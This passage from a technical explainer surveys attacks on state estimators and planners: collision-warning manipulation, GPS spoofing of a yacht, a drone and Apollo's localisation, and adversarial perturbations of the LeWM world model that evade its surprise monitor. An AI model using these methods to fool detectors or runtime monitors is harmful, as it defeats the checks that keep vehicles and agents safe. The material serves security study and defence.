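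The defender needs an accurate model too. These definitions assume the best possible detector, one with an exact model of normal readings, but real filters can fail their own tests without any attack, as the COVID-19 filter did. If an operator loosens the thresholds to avoid such false alarms, an attacker can distort the readings more than ε suggests without being detected. A calculated damage bound can therefore be too low when the defender's model is inaccurate, though it can also overstate the damage a poorly informed attacker could do.

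## How does an attacker steer a decision and not only spoil an estimate?

Most of the attackers described so far try to make the estimate as wrong as possible. A real attacker is more likely to want a particular outcome, such as a vehicle that brakes too late. That goal changes the best attack and the right way to measure its damage.

### When squared error is the wrong measure

Adding 0.2 to a reading was enough to make the lane-keeping vehicle steer when its estimate would otherwise have been 1.9, just below the threshold of 2.01. In general, if an unaltered reading would produce the estimate m, the attacker has to add

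(2.01 − m) / K

to the reading, which is 3.4 when m is 0. If m is already 4.5, the attacker could lower the estimate by 2 units, a far larger error than the one that made the vehicle steer, and the action would stay the same.

Accidental errors show the same pattern. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested a grid-based planner using 48 versions of a predictive model, with different amounts of two kinds of noise. One kind changed the total prediction error by a factor of 14 to 91 but had no measurable effect on how often the planner reached its goal. The other kind affected positions and did no harm until the errors exceeded half a grid cell, because the planner rounded smaller errors away. Two models had total errors within 1 per cent of each other, but their success rates differed by 60 percentage points.

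Squared error is a good measure of an attack's harm in some systems. In the control problem that Zhou and Hu study, the operator's costs are quadratic and the best command is a linear function of the estimate. An error in the estimate therefore changes the command proportionally, and the extra cost of a sensor attack grows with the square of the error. This relationship no longer holds when the decision depends on whether the estimate crosses a threshold.

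However, a single small push of the estimate across a threshold does almost no harm, because under an optimal policy the two actions have the same expected loss there. An attacker can do far more damage by holding the estimate on the wrong side while the true state keeps changing.

### Delaying a collision warning

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attack of this kind on a system that warns drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle in front. A Kalman filter tracks that vehicle's distance, velocity and acceleration relative to the driver's own, along the road and across it. At each step, a camera and a radar each report distance and velocity in both directions, giving the filter eight measurements.

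The warning light depends only on the estimated distance d and velocity v along the road, where v is negative if the gap is closing:

| Estimate | Light |
|---|---|
| v ≥ 0 | Green |
| v < 0 and d > d* | Yellow |
| v < 0 and d ≤ d* | Red |

The minimum safe distance is

d* = −1.2v + v²/(0.8g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance by which the gap closes in 1.2 seconds, the driver's reaction time, and the second is the distance needed to brake.

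In the main scenario, the driver travels at 27 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 17 m/s. The simulation runs in steps of 0.05 seconds. Without an attack, the light turns red at step 98 and the driver brakes 24 steps later, at a distance of 14.57 metres. Braking takes 12.76 metres, so the vehicles don't collide. The attacker delays the red light by 10 steps, which reduces the distance at braking to 9.58 metres, and the vehicles collide. The gap closes by half a metre per step, so a delay of four steps would have been enough to cause a crash. With the ten-step delay, the braking formula gives a relative speed of about 5 m/s at impact.

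The attacker looks for the changes to the camera readings with the smallest total square, subject to these conditions:

- the light has the attacker's chosen colour throughout a target interval, here green for steps 98 to 107;
- before that interval, the light has the colour it would have had anyway;
- the radar readings stay as they are;
- no single change exceeds a limit Δ;
- the false distances lie between 0 and 75 metres, and the false velocities between −30 and 30 m/s.

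Some of the conditions on the light are nonlinear, so Ma and colleagues replace them with slightly stricter linear ones. They also let the attacker violate the conditions at a very high penalty, because otherwise the problem might have no solution.

The attacker needs future measurements to plan ahead but can't see them. So at each step, the attacker estimates the true state, predicts the remaining measurements by running the model forward without noise, and computes the changes to make over the rest of the attack. The attacker then makes only the first change and repeats the calculation when the next measurement arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

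The attack turned all ten red lights green and left the earlier yellow lights unchanged. It worked mainly by raising the velocity readings, with small changes from about step 70 and much larger ones when the red light was due.

In a second scenario, the attacker causes a false alarm. The vehicle in front is pulling away at 1 m/s, but another follows 7 metres behind the driver. If the light turns red for 40 steps, the driver brakes for 2 seconds and the vehicle behind, whose driver is distracted, closes the gap by 7.84 metres, enough to cause a collision. The attacker raised the velocity readings for nine steps and then lowered them sharply. The drop resembled violent braking, so the filter's acceleration estimate fell from 8.1 to −16 m/s² in one step and later to about −30. This error lowered the velocity estimate further. The attack failed to produce the target light at the first of the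 40 steps but still caused the collision.

Time to prepare mattered most in this second scenario. An attacker who started only when the target interval began missed the first three lights, and the driver didn't brake for long enough to cause a crash. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, the attacker missed only one light and the crash happened. In the late-warning scenario, the same preparation reduced the missed lights from one to zero, but the crash would have happened without it, because the simulated driver reacts only to a red light that lasts 24 steps.

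Ma and colleagues also tested a greedy attacker, who always pushes the camera readings as far as possible in the useful direction, without planning ahead. The table compares the two attackers when each has 1.25 seconds (25 steps) before the target interval.

| Attack | Target lights missed | Earlier lights changed | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late warning, planned | 0 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 4,400 |
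| Late warning, greedy | 0 of 10 | 23 of 25 | 130,000 |
| False alarm, planned | 1 of 40 | 14 of 25 | 76,000 |
| False alarm, greedy | 0 of 40 | 25 of 25 | 170,000 |

The greedy attacker hit the target lights at least as often, but had much less control over the earlier ones. In the false-alarm scenario, the greedy attack turned green lights red too early, while the planned attack turned them yellow, which doesn't make the driver brake. In the late-warning scenario, the greedy attack only turned yellow lights green. Many production vehicles show drivers neither colour, so the main benefit of planning in that scenario was needing only about a thirtieth of the manipulation.

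### Would a consistency check have caught it?

Ma and colleagues call their attack stealthy because the driver sees nothing unusual before the target interval. They restrict the false readings to physical ranges but don't test them against the filter's innovations. Their main experiments also set no limit Δ on individual changes. When they added one to the late-warning attack, the attacker got no green lights with a limit of 14 and four with 16, and needed 18 to get all ten.

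Most of the manipulation is in the velocity, so a change of 18 means the camera shows a vehicle moving away at 8 m/s while the radar shows one approaching at 10 m/s. To keep the light green, the attacker has to hold the estimated velocity at or above zero, so the unaltered radar readings differ from the filter's predictions by at least about 10 m/s at every step. A chi-squared test on these innovations would almost certainly raise an alarm. In the false-alarm scenario, the estimated acceleration of −30 m/s² is about three times that of gravity, far more than an ordinary car can achieve by braking. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that an attacker can target a decision than that the attacker can avoid statistical detection while doing so.

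Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, add the missing constraint on detection. Their attacker tries to bring a system to a chosen state and keep it there. At every step, the shift in the innovations, squared and divided by their normal variance, must not exceed a limit β. This also limits the chance that a chi-squared test raises an alarm. For example, with one sensor and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, β = 1 guarantees an alarm rate of at most 34 per cent, and the actual rate for a shift of that size is 17 per cent. Their earlier paper, *Cyber Physical Attacks with Control Objectives* (2016), had the attacker weigh detectability against other goals, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the alarm rate.

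A limit at every step means the attacker has to plan ahead. The filter and the controller carry the effect of each false reading forward, so a change that stays within the limit now may make a large innovation unavoidable later. The attacker can only choose changes that leave some way to stay within the limit until the attack ends.

Chen, Kar and Moura simulated an attacker trying to bring a helicopter with ten sensors and four control inputs to chosen vertical and sideways velocities. An attacker who controlled all the inputs and eight sensors succeeded without shifting the innovations at all. With only two inputs and four sensors, the attacker's best option under the same restriction was to do nothing. When β was 1, this weaker attacker succeeded and used the full allowance. Planning only one step ahead made the attacker less successful, especially when β was small.

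This kind of attack doesn't depend on a human driver. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), an attacker adds small, sustained biases to a vehicle's measurement of its own speed. The cruise control uses the false speed to calculate the safe following distance and its acceleration commands. In the simulation, the gap to the vehicle in front first grew and then collapsed until the vehicles collided, even though a Kalman filter processed the measurements.

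The attacker may not need to know the victim's software either. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data with one another. An attacker who takes part in the sharing can make an approaching vehicle appear further away over several frames, so the victim predicts no conflict. These attacks remained about as dangerous against prediction models they were not designed for, because they mainly corrupt the tracking that comes before prediction.

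### Leading a robot to a decoy

Some attackers can falsify a sensor only once, before the victim starts to move. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) considers a robot that navigates using beacons. An attacker can make one beacon look like another, at a cost, and wants to maximise the chance that the robot ends up at a decoy location. In one example, the attacker is a security system that spoofs the beacons to lead an intruding robot to a guard tower.

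A partially observable Markov decision process models the robot's surroundings as a set of states, the probability of moving between them after each action, and the observation each state produces. The robot chooses its actions with a finite-state controller, a table that maps the latest observation and a small memory to an action and a new memory. An attack is a rule that replaces some observations with others, and its total cost must stay within a budget.

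For any attack, the chance of reaching the decoy is easy to calculate. It is 1 at the decoy, and everywhere else it is the average of the chances from the possible next situations, weighted by their probabilities. But finding the best attack is NP-hard. Rahmani and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the most total value within a weight limit. They turn each item into a location that the robot visits with a probability proportional to the item's value. Falsifying the observation there sends the robot to the decoy and counts the item's weight toward the attacker's limit. The best attack therefore gives the best way to pack the knapsack. In practice, they find attacks with an integer program that has a yes-or-no variable for each possible replacement of an observation.

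In the main experiment, a robot crosses a grid of 25 cells from one corner to the opposite one, with a hazard in the centre as the decoy. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Signals from seven sensors guide the robot.

| Budget | Chance of reaching the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.862 |
| 4 or more | 0.864 |

A single replaced observation causes most of the damage by making the robot turn north too early, onto a path that leads straight to the hazard. The average number of false observations would be a poor guide to this damage, which depends on where they occur.

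The robot's first observation must be true, because the robot knows where it starts, but the later ones don't have to look normal. The controller keeps no belief about the robot's position. A robot with a map and a Bayesian filter might detect a signal that it shouldn't receive in its current area, so the attacker would have to mislead the filter too.

### Trading disruption against plausibility

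Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, include plausibility but not a particular decision. Their decision-maker has a joint Gaussian model of some observed quantities and some hidden ones, and infers the hidden ones from the data. The attacker replaces the true data z′ with false data z and maximises

w₁ × disruption + w₂ × plausibility

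Disruption is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs that the true and false data produce. As in a Kalman filter, the data affect only the mean of the belief, so disruption is half the squared shift in the mean, measured relative to the belief's uncertainty. Plausibility is the logarithm of the false data's probability density relative to that of the most probable data.

Disruption and plausibility are both quadratic. In the lane-keeping example with one reading, if the true reading matches the prediction, a false innovation e causes a disruption of 0.30e² and reduces plausibility by 0.20e². With equal weights, the attacker always gains by making e larger, so only a hard limit on the reading limits the attack. With several readings, the attacker's optimization problem is easy to solve when plausibility dominates, but generally NP-hard when disruption does.

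One example applies the method to house prices in Arizona. The decision-maker infers average prices in four counties from those in the other eleven, and the attacker can change each observed price by up to $15,000. The attack changed eight of the eleven prices by the full $15,000. The estimate for Cochise County rose from $45,000 to $75,000, twice the largest change to any observed price. The disruption was 255, compared with 109 for random changes within the same limits.

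The attacker doesn't need to know the model exactly. Caballero and colleagues consider an attacker who has only a probability distribution over possible models and optimises the average result over models sampled from it. This worked almost as well as knowing the exact model when the distribution was centred on the true one. With two less accurate distributions, the disruption fell to 58 and 38, well below that caused by random changes.

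In the state-space example, an object moves through a plane at a nearly constant velocity, and the attacker has all 11 position readings before altering them. With a limit of 10 per cent on each change and equal weights, the false readings implied roughly the right velocity but a different path. With more weight on disruption, they implied roughly the right path but a lower speed. When the limit was 50 per cent, the pattern reversed. The difference between these errors is crucial to an attacker who wants to cause a collision at a certain place and time, but not to one who only wants the estimate to be wrong.

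The measure of plausibility also gives its highest score to the most probable set of readings, which contains no noise, even though a test of the innovations' variance would flag such readings. The divergence between the distributions of false and normal readings would avoid this weakness, because missing noise increases it.

### The attacker's problem in general

These studies solve parts of one problem. Let L(x, u) be the loss when the system takes action u in the true state x. The attacker chooses false readings to

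maximise E[ΣL(x, u)], where u = π(belief based on the false readings)

subject to three limits:

- access: the attacker can change only certain readings, and only on the basis of information already available;
- effort: the total cost of the changes stays within a budget;
- detectability: the divergence between false and normal readings, or the alarm rate of a particular test, stays below a limit.

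The operator chooses an action based on its belief about the state, but the loss depends on the true state. The objective has no separate term for estimation error, so an error matters only if it leads to a worse action. The attacker's preferred loss can also differ from the operator's, for example when the attacker wants the system to reach a decoy.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Access | Limit or penalty on effort | Limit or penalty on detectability |
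|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Chosen warning lights | Camera | Total squared change | Physical ranges, unchanged earlier lights |
| Chen, Kar and Moura | Chosen state | Some sensors and inputs | None | Shift in the innovations at each step |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Arrival at a decoy | Observations, once in advance | Budget | None |
| Caballero and colleagues | Any large change in belief | All observed data | Limit on each change | Probability density of the data |
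| Zhou and Hu | High cost to the operator | State and sensors | Penalty on pushing the state | Total divergence |

None of the five combines a threshold decision with a limit that covers every possible test. The lane-keeping example suggests that such a limit would matter even for very small changes. Suppose the attacker adds 0.2 to a reading only when the estimate would otherwise fall within 0.12 below the steering threshold. If steering didn't affect the vehicle's later positions, this would happen in about 1.5 per cent of steps. It would hardly affect a chi-squared test, but estimates just below 2.01 would disappear and those just above would become about twice as common. The divergence is about 0.02 per step, as much as for a constant bias of 2. If the attacker acted on a random half of these opportunities, the divergence would fall by about four fifths.

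## What has happened when real navigation systems were deceived?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations. The best real-world evidence comes from satellite navigation. GPS spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals that make a receiver report a false position. It differs from jamming, which drowns out the genuine signals. Spoofing works against civil GPS receivers because the signals they use are neither encrypted nor authenticated.

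### A yacht in the Mediterranean

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used counterfeit GPS signals to lead a 65-metre yacht off its route, with the captain's consent. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the test in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The signals made the ship appear to drift slowly to one side. The captain steered to correct this, so the reported position stayed within 200 metres of the route while the ship itself moved away from it.

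The false drift was 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot, for the first 200 metres, then 2 metres per second until the ship was 700 metres off its route. The researchers then held the ship on a track parallel to that route.

A false GPS drift of one knot is easy to mistake for an ocean current. Navigators can calculate a ship's position from its compass and speed, and they attribute any gap between that position and the GPS position to currents and wind. A filter that estimates the current likewise counts much of a false drift as current, just as other filters absorb a constant bias.

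Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector around such a filter and later ran it on the ship's logged data. It applied a chi-squared test to one GPS position every 250 seconds. If the interval were much shorter, a slow drift would hardly change any single innovation, and if it were much longer, an attacker could finish between two tests. The ship's speed log was not working, so they assumed a constant speed of 15 knots.

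The series of tests was run with five different starting times. None raised an alarm before the ship was 200 metres off its route. Four detected the faster stage before the ship was 700 metres off.

This result follows from the noise settings in the paper's main example, which give the innovations a standard deviation of roughly 40 metres. In 250 seconds, the slow drift moves the reported position by 125 metres, or about three standard deviations. The detector was set to allow only one false alarm a month, which put its threshold above four standard deviations. The faster drift moves the position by 500 metres in the same time, far beyond the threshold. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would probably have caught the slow drift too, but would also have given the crew a false alarm every 83 minutes on average.

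The detector works better where a ship has more room. For a limit of 200 metres, Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that the worst attack they considered has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the limit undetected. With a limit of 3 kilometres and a test every 100 minutes, that chance falls to 67 per cent, and it approaches zero only when the limit is about 7 kilometres.

The people on board didn't notice the slow drift either. The captain told Fox News that the bridge was "absolutely unaware of any difference" and that no alarms went off, according to Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops*. The crew knew the attack was coming, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, but the ship was out of sight of land. A backup GPS receiver would have picked up the same false signals.

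Crews can overlook much larger errors. In 1995, the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and the GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position from compass and speed. No attacker was involved. The error grew to 31 kilometres, and the crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and ran aground near Nantucket. Bhatti and Humphreys note that the industry later made the loss of a GPS signal more obvious on the bridge. A spoofing attack would not trigger that warning, because the signal never disappears.

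The yacht test shows that the attack is possible, but one voyage is too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers had two advantages that a real attacker might lack. Their transmitter was on board, and a separate antenna gave them the ship's true position.

### A drone at White Sands

The same laboratory had already deceived a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) explain that the drone's extended Kalman filter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The drone was hovering at about 18 metres, 620 metres from the transmitter.

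The researchers altered the position and velocity that the GPS receiver reported. When the filter's estimate moved away from the hover point, the autopilot flew the drone in the opposite direction. This gave the researchers short-term control in all three dimensions.

The altimeter did not protect the drone from false GPS signals, because the filter used the GPS vertical velocity to predict the next height. The filter ignored the GPS height and took direct height measurements only from the altimeter, but a false upward velocity raised the height estimate before each altimeter reading could correct it. The autopilot responded by descending. The researchers forced the drone down this way in their last three demonstrations.

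Shepard and colleagues mention no consistency check on the drone and give no success rate. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the drone as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) call the control in their field test "rudimentary" and report that navigation errors made the drone crash. To guide a drone precisely, an attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how the autopilot will react.

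### Why combining sensors did not always help

Self-driving cars combine more accurate sensors, which should make GPS spoofing harder. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drift with Devil* on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system. Its Kalman filter receives one GPS position per second and five lidar positions, which are found by matching laser scans of the surroundings to a map. An inertial unit measures the car's motion between readings. A chi-squared test discards or down-weights readings that are too far from the filter's prediction. The filter's normal error is about 5 centimetres.

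On a local road, a sideways error of 0.9 metres in a car's estimated position is enough to take it off the road, and an error of 2.4 metres takes it into the opposite lane. On a highway, the distances are 1.9 and 2.9 metres. When the estimate shifts to the right, the car steers left to compensate.

The researchers first searched for the most damaging false GPS readings in ten-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76 per cent of the windows, even the best attack moved the estimate by less than 0.9 metres. The chi-squared test limited the effect of the first false reading to 6 centimetres, and the lidar then corrected most of it. With artificial data without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres.

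But in 14 per cent of the windows from the real drive, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. These windows tended to occur when the uncertainty of the filter or the lidar was unusually high. When a filter's prediction is uncertain, the filter moves its estimate further towards each reading. If the lidar readings are uncertain too, the GPS reading gets most of the weight.

The following calculation uses made-up uncertainties to show the size of the effect. The attacker sends one false GPS reading, the largest that a chi-squared test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will accept. Five correct lidar readings follow, with no process noise in between.

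| | Filter and lidar confident | Filter and lidar uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's standard deviation | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Lidar's standard deviation | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| GPS standard deviation | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Gain for the GPS reading | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Largest false offset that passes | 22 cm | 62 cm |
| Shift in the estimate | 4 cm | 56 cm |
| Shift left after five lidar readings | 1 cm | 47 cm |

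After the false reading, the filter in the right-hand column calculates a small uncertainty for an estimate that is wrong by half a metre. If the lidar then recovers its usual accuracy of 5 centimetres, the test rejects its correct readings as outliers, because it accepts only lidar readings within about 20 centimetres of the prediction. Shen, Won and colleagues observed the same effect in Apollo and call it the take-over effect. Once the lidar readings fail the test, nothing counteracts the false GPS signal.

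This agrees with the results on corrupted sensors. Only GPS and lidar measure position directly, and two sensors are too few to determine which one is corrupted. The inertial unit can help identify it only briefly, because it measures changes in motion, not position.

An attacker outside the car can't observe the filter's uncertainty, so the attack, called FusionRipper, has two stages. In the first, the attacker follows the car, adds a constant offset to its GPS position and waits until the car strays unusually far from the centre of its lane. This suggests that the filter is vulnerable, so in the second stage the attacker increases the offset exponentially. The table gives the success rates on the Apollo recording for attacks lasting up to two minutes.

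| Attack | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets of up to 10 metres | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recordings, the two-stage attack took the car off the road at least 97 per cent of the time and into the opposite lane at least 91 per cent of the time. It needed about half a minute on average. These figures use the best settings for each recording, which an attacker wouldn't know beforehand. With settings chosen from other drives, the average success rates fell to 84 and 81 per cent.

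The take-over effect is better established than its cause. The researchers linked it to uncertainty using only one four-minute recording. The other five recordings lacked the map that the lidar needs, so the researchers gave the filter perfect lidar positions with a constant, typical uncertainty. The attack still worked, so poor lidar can't be necessary.

Two other filters were easier to deceive. Even random offsets took the car off the road more than 95 per cent of the time. But these filters' normal errors were 1 to 2 metres, already more than the 0.9 metres that counted as a successful attack, so this result reflects their instability as much as the attack.

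No one attacked a real car in this study, and recorded sensor data doesn't respond to the car's steering. When the researchers added the effects of steering to the Apollo data, the success rates fell only slightly, to 97 and 94 per cent. In a simulator that ran the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

### Interference at sea and in the air in 2026

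Reported interference usually looks very different from these tests. On the night of 29 January 2026, at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast positions that suddenly jumped. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands also reported problems, and fixed reference stations on land recorded anomalies. All the ships reached port safely.

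A military GPS test, not an attack, probably caused the incident, but it is still a good example of crude interference. The crews radioed the port's traffic service to report the problem, and even a simple speed check would reject the data, because no container ship can travel at 100 knots. The false drift in the yacht test was a hundred times slower.

The most persistent interference of 2026 has been around the Strait of Hormuz, during the conflict between Iran and the United States. In its advisory of 24 September 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on security, mentioned recurring satellite-navigation interference in the Arabian Gulf. By its advisory of 12 November 2026, the interference had increased there and was persisting in the strait. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming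 was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Unlike the yacht's crew, who saw nothing wrong, these crews know that their GPS is unreliable.

Some false positions deceive other people rather than the ship's own navigation system. Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In November 2026, an Iranian tanker with no previous track signalled that it had passed a US blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) treats this unlikely voyage as a possible deception. Such broadcasts can also distort official figures. UKMTO, the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, relies on AIS alone to count ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026).

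### How rare is a deception fitted to its victim?

Bhatti and Humphreys wrote that there were no confirmed reports of malicious GPS deception. Reports of spoofing have since become common. Shen, Won and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 cases affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. But investigators can count only the cases that leave a visible trace, and few attacks tailored to a particular victim's filter have been publicly documented.

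How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how likely such an attack is to become public. If each attack independently has a probability t of becoming public, the chance that N attacks all stay unknown is (1 − t)^N. With t at 5 per cent, that chance is 60 per cent for ten attacks but less than 1 per cent for a hundred. The lack of known cases would then be good evidence against hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence against a handful.

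There are reasons to think t is low. A deceived ship broadcasts its false position over AIS, so outside observers would see it following its planned route, without the jumps that exposed the interference off California. The ship's log would contain the same false positions. If the ship ran aground, investigators would know the logged position was wrong, but they might blame a faulty receiver or the crew, as with the Royal Majesty.

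Even after a vehicle is captured, it may be unclear whether its navigation system was deceived. When Iran obtained a CIA drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had spoofed the drone's GPS. Shepard and colleagues consider the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, although some experts suggested that it might have switched to civilian signals when the military ones were jammed.

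An attack that ends in a collision or stolen cargo attracts a serious investigation. In busy waters, nearby ships might also pick up the false signal and report implausible positions. A lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks than against small diversions.

These attacks are also hard to carry out, which is a separate reason to expect few of them. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated effort. An attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic can jam signals instead, which is far easier. Equipment has become less of an obstacle, and Shen, Won and colleagues cite a basic spoofer that costs $223. But the attacker still has to track the victim accurately throughout the attack, and FusionRipper also requires trial runs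 on the same model of car to find good settings.

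## How do these attacks work on learned world models and agents?

Most of the estimators described so far rely on a measurement equation that an engineer wrote. A robot that works from camera images rarely has one, because no simple formula gives an image from the positions of the objects in it. It can instead use an encoder, a neural network trained to turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which takes the place of the estimated state. A world model adds a second network that predicts how the embedding will change after each action, so the robot can compare the likely results of different plans.

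A small perturbation can do more when the measurement is an image. In the lane-keeping example, a large shift in the estimate takes a large false reading. An image contains many more numbers than that single reading, and small changes to all of them can add up. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a network multiplies each value by +1 or −1 and adds the results. An attacker who raises every value with a weight of +1 by ε and lowers every other value by ε shifts the sum by 150,528ε. Random noise of up to ε per value mostly cancels out, so it typically shifts the sum by only about 224ε, or 672 times less. Real encoders aren't linear, but the same effect helps explain why they can tolerate noise and still be easy to attack.

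To be plausible, an attack must therefore keep the altered image looking normal and make the sequence of inferred states change in the way the model predicts. An invisible change to one image can fail the second condition by making an object seem to jump across the scene.

### A block in the wrong place

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attack LeWorldModel (LeWM), a world model whose weights anyone can download. Their main test is Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a goal position and angle. The operator specifies the goal with an image. LeWM then works as follows:

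1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings of 192 numbers each.
2. The planner tries 300 action sequences, and the second network predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The planner keeps the sequences whose final embedding is closest to the goal's, in squared distance, and searches again near them, for 30 rounds in total.
4. The robot acts on the best plan, then plans again from a new image.

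The planner starts from the embedding of the latest image. Unlike a Kalman filter, it does not average this embedding with a prediction, so it has no gain to limit the effect of a false image.

The attacker knows the encoder's weights and can alter images before they reach it, but can't change the weights, the prediction network or the planner. To make the block appear 17 pixels from its true position, the attacker renders the same scene with the block moved and encodes that picture. The next step is to find an altered version of the true image with nearly the same embedding:

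minimise ‖E(o′) − E(õ)‖², with every value of o′ within ε of o

Here E is the encoder, o the true image, õ the picture with the block moved and o′ the altered image. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets each one change by at most four levels, too little for people to notice. The attacker adjusts o′ in about a hundred small steps, each time calculating whether raising or lowering each value would bring the embeddings closer. This takes half a second on one graphics processor.

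The method resembles the attack on a nonlinear power grid, where the attacker sends the readings that another state would have produced. Here, though, the altered image still shows the block in its true place, and only its embedding matches the other scene.

Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate positions from the embeddings of unaltered images, then used it to find out what the altered embeddings represent. They count an attack as successful if this network places the block closer to the false pose than to the true one, so a shift of slightly more than half the intended distance is enough.

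| False scene | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Block moved 9 pixels | 95% | – |
| Block rotated 45° | 81% | 95% |
| Block moved 17 pixels | 73% | 98% |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 24% | 90% |

At 4/255, the attack succeeded in 73 to 95 per cent of scenes for the smaller changes, but usually failed for the largest one. Random noise of 8/255 succeeded in less than 1 per cent of scenes. With the 17-pixel shift, the pusher's inferred position changed by only about 6 pixels.

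The attacker can shift the block's estimated position separately from the pusher's because, within any one scene, moving the block and moving the pusher change the embedding in nearly perpendicular directions. However, the direction for the block changes as the block moves. After 32 pixels, the total change in the embedding has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with its initial direction. In a linear grid model, the same false data Hc works in every state, whereas an attack on LeWM needs a new perturbation for each image.

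The block also has the largest effect on the planner's objective. Moving it by one pixel changes the embedding about three times as much as moving the pusher the same distance. Swapping only the block's pose between two scenes accounts for 99 per cent of the squared distance between their embeddings, which is the quantity the planner minimises.

### From a false pose to a failed plan

An attacker can apply the perturbation to the goal image once, before the robot starts, so that the robot tracks the true scene but works towards the wrong goal. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the goal image unchanged and perturb every camera image that the planner uses.

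Across 300 Push-T episodes, the robot succeeded 87 per cent of the time without an attack. With changes of 4/255, success fell to 32 per cent when the attacker altered the goal image and 35 per cent when the attacker altered the camera images. Noise of 8/255 in either the goal image or the camera images left success at about 88 per cent. When the planner received an ordinary picture of the false goal, the block still ended up close enough to the true goal in 18 per cent of episodes. The barely visible change to the goal image therefore lowered the success rate by about four fifths as much as a completely false goal did.

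The failures also went in the direction the attacker chose. At 8/255, the block finished closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65 per cent of episodes.

The next table shows how often the robot succeeded on four tasks when the attacker altered the goal image.

| Task | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | Ordinary picture of the false goal | Noise of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87% | 32% | 21% | 18% | 88% |
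| Two-Room (moving between rooms) | 86% | 38% | 30% | 38% | 87% |
| Reacher (positioning an arm) | 61% | 30% | 26% | 18% | 60% |
| Cube (placing a cube) | 70% | 54% | 53% | 56% | 71% |

The attack on Cube changed the embedding as thoroughly as the one on Push-T but did much less damage. As with the planners that round away small errors, a false state only does harm if the task depends on it. In 73 per cent of Cube episodes, the cube started close enough to the goal. In the other episodes, the robot succeeded only 39 per cent of the time even without an attack, so the attack had fewer successes to prevent.

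In the Reacher task, the encoder can also fail without an attacker. When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew the goal images with their own software, the checkered floor shifted slightly. The arm was in the same position, but the shifted floor changed the embedding more than a real arm movement of 23 degrees did, and it reduced success from 56 to 27 per cent. They therefore used real images from the dataset as false goals for this task, to avoid mistaking the effect of the floor for the effect of the attack.

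### What a surprise monitor detects

LeWM has one built-in runtime check on its inputs, called surprise. This is the squared distance between the embedding it predicted for the next image and the embedding of the image that arrives. It is a squared innovation, like the one in the chi-squared test, but not divided by its normal variance.

Bhosikar and colleagues tested the monitor on 498 short clips with the block shifted by 17 pixels. They set the threshold for a 5 per cent false alarm rate and tried several perturbation sizes.

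| Altered images | Increase in surprise | Clips detected |
|---|---|---|
| One camera image | 23 to 132 times | 100% |
| Every camera image, consistently | 2.8 to 5.6 times | 42–59% |
| Goal image | Not measured | None |

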